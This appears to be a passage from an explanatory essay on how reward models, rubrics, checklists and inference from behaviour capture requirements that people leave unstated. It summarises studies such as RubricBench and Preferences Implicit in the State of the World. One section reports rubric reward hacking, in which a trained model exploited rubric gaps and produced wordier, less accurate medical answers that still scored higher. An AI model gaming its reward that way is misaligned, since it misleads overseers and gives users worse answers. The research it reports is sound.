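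Models can also fail to use the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues told the judge models that they were collecting bad examples and should give poor answers higher ratings. On one dataset, Llama 3 Instruct 8B still rated the ordinarily better answer higher 86.5% of the time, when the ideal was zero. GPT-4 Turbo did so 30.9% of the time and the fine-tuned reward model 29.3%.

The second term, guessing the context, looks like the harder problem. Without context, the fine-tuned model matched 77.2% of real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two answers, it matched 78.1%. This rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which answer the user chose, but such a context may do little more than describe the chosen answer.

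A person's earlier choices are a fairer source of unstated criteria. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users, then infer each user's profile from some of their choices. Agreement with the users' later choices rose from 52.8% without a profile to 63.7% with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. The true profile gave 80.3%. Real people are presumably less consistent than these simulated users.

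### Turning a rubric into a score

A rubric lists the criteria that an answer to one particular prompt should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the recommended dose), three important ones, one optional one, and one pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. In the experiments these categories had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion (or avoids the pitfall), and the score is:

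score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights here add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except explaining why the first dose is partial (0.7) and mentioning the risk (0.9) scores 3.7 / 5.3, or 0.70. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked better.

They trained a small model on such scores and tested it on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics a model had written from reference answers, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. Training on a judge's ratings without a rubric gave 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see the reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which probably favours models trained that way.

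*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with reward models trained on preference pairs, which were not among those alternatives. The researchers had a language model read answers of varying quality to each prompt, list the ways an answer could fail, and turn the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. A judge model then scored two new answers on every question, with help from short programs for checks such as required keywords. The answer with the higher weighted average became the winner of a preference pair, and the pairs were used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the reward-model baselines, Skywork or ArmoRM picked the winners instead.

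| Source of the choices | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists did best on the first two tests, which measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements, but Skywork did better on the two tests of general helpfulness, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The reward models were also more accurate on safety. On a standard set of comparisons, Skywork picked the safer answer 93.0% of the time and the checklists 71.4%. A harmful request doesn't include an instruction to refuse it, so a checklist drawn from the request may well omit refusal.

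### What rubric writers leave out

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models trained on checklists sometimes gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To fix this, the team added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and suit its context. Few people would think to include that requirement in a list of criteria for a translation or a recipe.

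*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models omit when they write rubrics. Experts wrote short rubrics for 1,147 prompts without seeing any answers, and included requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better of two answers 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the experts'. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models compared, and generating more rubrics per prompt didn't close it.

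One prompt asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The experts' rubric requires the answer to point out that the interest rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks for the rate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better or hid a mistake, so the gap on everyday prompts is probably smaller. The test also treats the experts' rubrics as complete, so it can't detect anything that both the experts and the models took for granted.

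A model can learn to exploit gaps in the rubric it is trained on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts with machine-generated rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

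This result comes from a run with a strong grader, so poor grading doesn't explain it. A weaker grader caused further trouble. By the end of medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly marked as met. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics covered. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is feasible, but no writer can list every way it might mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics did somewhat better, at 76.1% and 22.5%. This evidence is correlational, and nobody knows what the right balance would be.

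Adding prohibitions to a rubric may not be enough if a model writes them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the prohibitions, which they call pitfalls, from their machine-written rubrics made no difference to the trained model's score. They suspect that writing useful pitfalls takes human experience of how answers go wrong.

Some systems leave out the obvious on purpose. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a rubric generator instructed to skip requirements that every plausible response would trivially meet. Such requirements can't separate the current answers, so omitting them does no harm at first. But answers change during training, and training does little to preserve behaviour that doesn't affect the score. Length limits also cause omissions. In the tests in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a large share of the criteria missing from short rubrics had been generated but then dropped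 by the ranking step. These omissions may be easier to fix than criteria that were never generated. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training starts.

### An unbroken vase

People forget to tell a robot what to avoid for much the same reason. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that such preferences are easy to forget because our surroundings already satisfy them. For example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. But she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which she probably would have done if she didn't care about it.

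Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a careless person has a 25% chance of breaking the vase each day and a careful person never breaks it. The probability that the vase survives ten days with a careless owner is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the robot initially thought Alice was equally likely to be careless or careful, it should be about 57% sure she is careful after seeing the vase survive one day, and about 95% sure after ten. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing about Alice's carefulness.

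Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for many possible preferences at once. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and that she usually but not always takes the actions that lead to more reward. For any set of weights θ, it can then calculate the probability of the room the robot sees, s₀, by adding up every path Alice could have taken to get there:

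P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(path | θ) over all paths that end in s₀

The algorithm searches for the weights that make the observed room most likely, while favouring small weights. The robot adds these weights to the reward for its stated task and uses the total to plan.

Shah and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, against two simpler methods. One penalises any change to the room's features, and the other penalises actions that put some states permanently out of reach. All three methods spared the vase. When the room also contained a moving toy train, the method that penalises any change broke the train to keep it in place. In another world the robot had no stated task, but the basket near some apple trees already contained two apples. Only Shah and colleagues' method inferred that Alice wanted apples and had the robot keep picking them. It was also the only one to keep the train supplied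 with batteries when the instructions didn't ask for that.

The method failed in the fifth world, where the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. The inferred preferences did not cover the vase, as in the example of the corner, while both simple methods avoided it. The method succeeded when the robot was unsure where Alice had started, because from some starting points the vase would have been in her way.

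The method requires the robot to know in advance how the world works, which features might matter and roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it still tends to learn what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if it thinks she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she doesn't want apples very much. Shah and colleagues call the first two assumptions unrealistic and present the work as a demonstration. They also point out that the method wouldn't discover that people want oxygen in the air, because people did nothing to put it there.

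This approach is appealing because the evidence already exists. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes it as effectively free wherever people have acted. The approach also avoids reporting bias in the strict sense, because Alice never had to decide whether the vase was worth mentioning.

### Guessing what a prompt leaves out

Language models constantly guess at unstated wishes, based on their training. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how good these guesses are. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements, and scripts or a judge model checked the output for all 20.

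The three models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They did best on formatting, at 70.7%, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather, at 22.9%. Developers didn't seem to know which requirements the models would meet without being told. The models would have met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts anyway, so developers often included instructions they could have left out.

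The guesses were also unstable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions and other outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no test to catch the change.

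Stating every requirement can also make models follow them less reliably. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o managed only 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for the best subset to state. It raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and cut prompt length by over 40%. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and may be better at guessing unstated requirements and following longer lists, but updates can still change how a model handles whatever the prompt leaves out.

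### What each method has to know first

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to invent a source, but no annotator has mentioned this because it seems too obvious. The developer could add context by telling the reward model that the user is a historian. This helps only if the model has already learned that historians need real sources and gives this enough weight. Pitis and colleagues' tests show that models can fail to follow even a blunt instruction. If the developer guesses the context wrongly, the model may apply the wrong standard with more confidence than before.

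A rubric doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of historians, but somebody has to think of the rule. If nobody does, training may reward longer answers with more references, some of them invented. This can do more damage than poorly chosen context, because the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

Inferring criteria from behaviour doesn't require anyone to think of the rule. Historians could easily make up references but seldom do, which is evidence that they care whether sources are real. But whoever builds the system must make it able to distinguish real sources from invented ones, and must have a reasonable model of how historians choose what to write. Behaviour also gives no evidence when people never had the opportunity to do the harmful thing, as with the vase in the corner.

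Leaving a language model to infer unstated requirements takes the least preparation but is the least reliable approach, because the next version may infer them differently. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every known requirement after each update, including those the prompt doesn't state, but these tests can only catch the loss of a behaviour that someone has already recognised as important.
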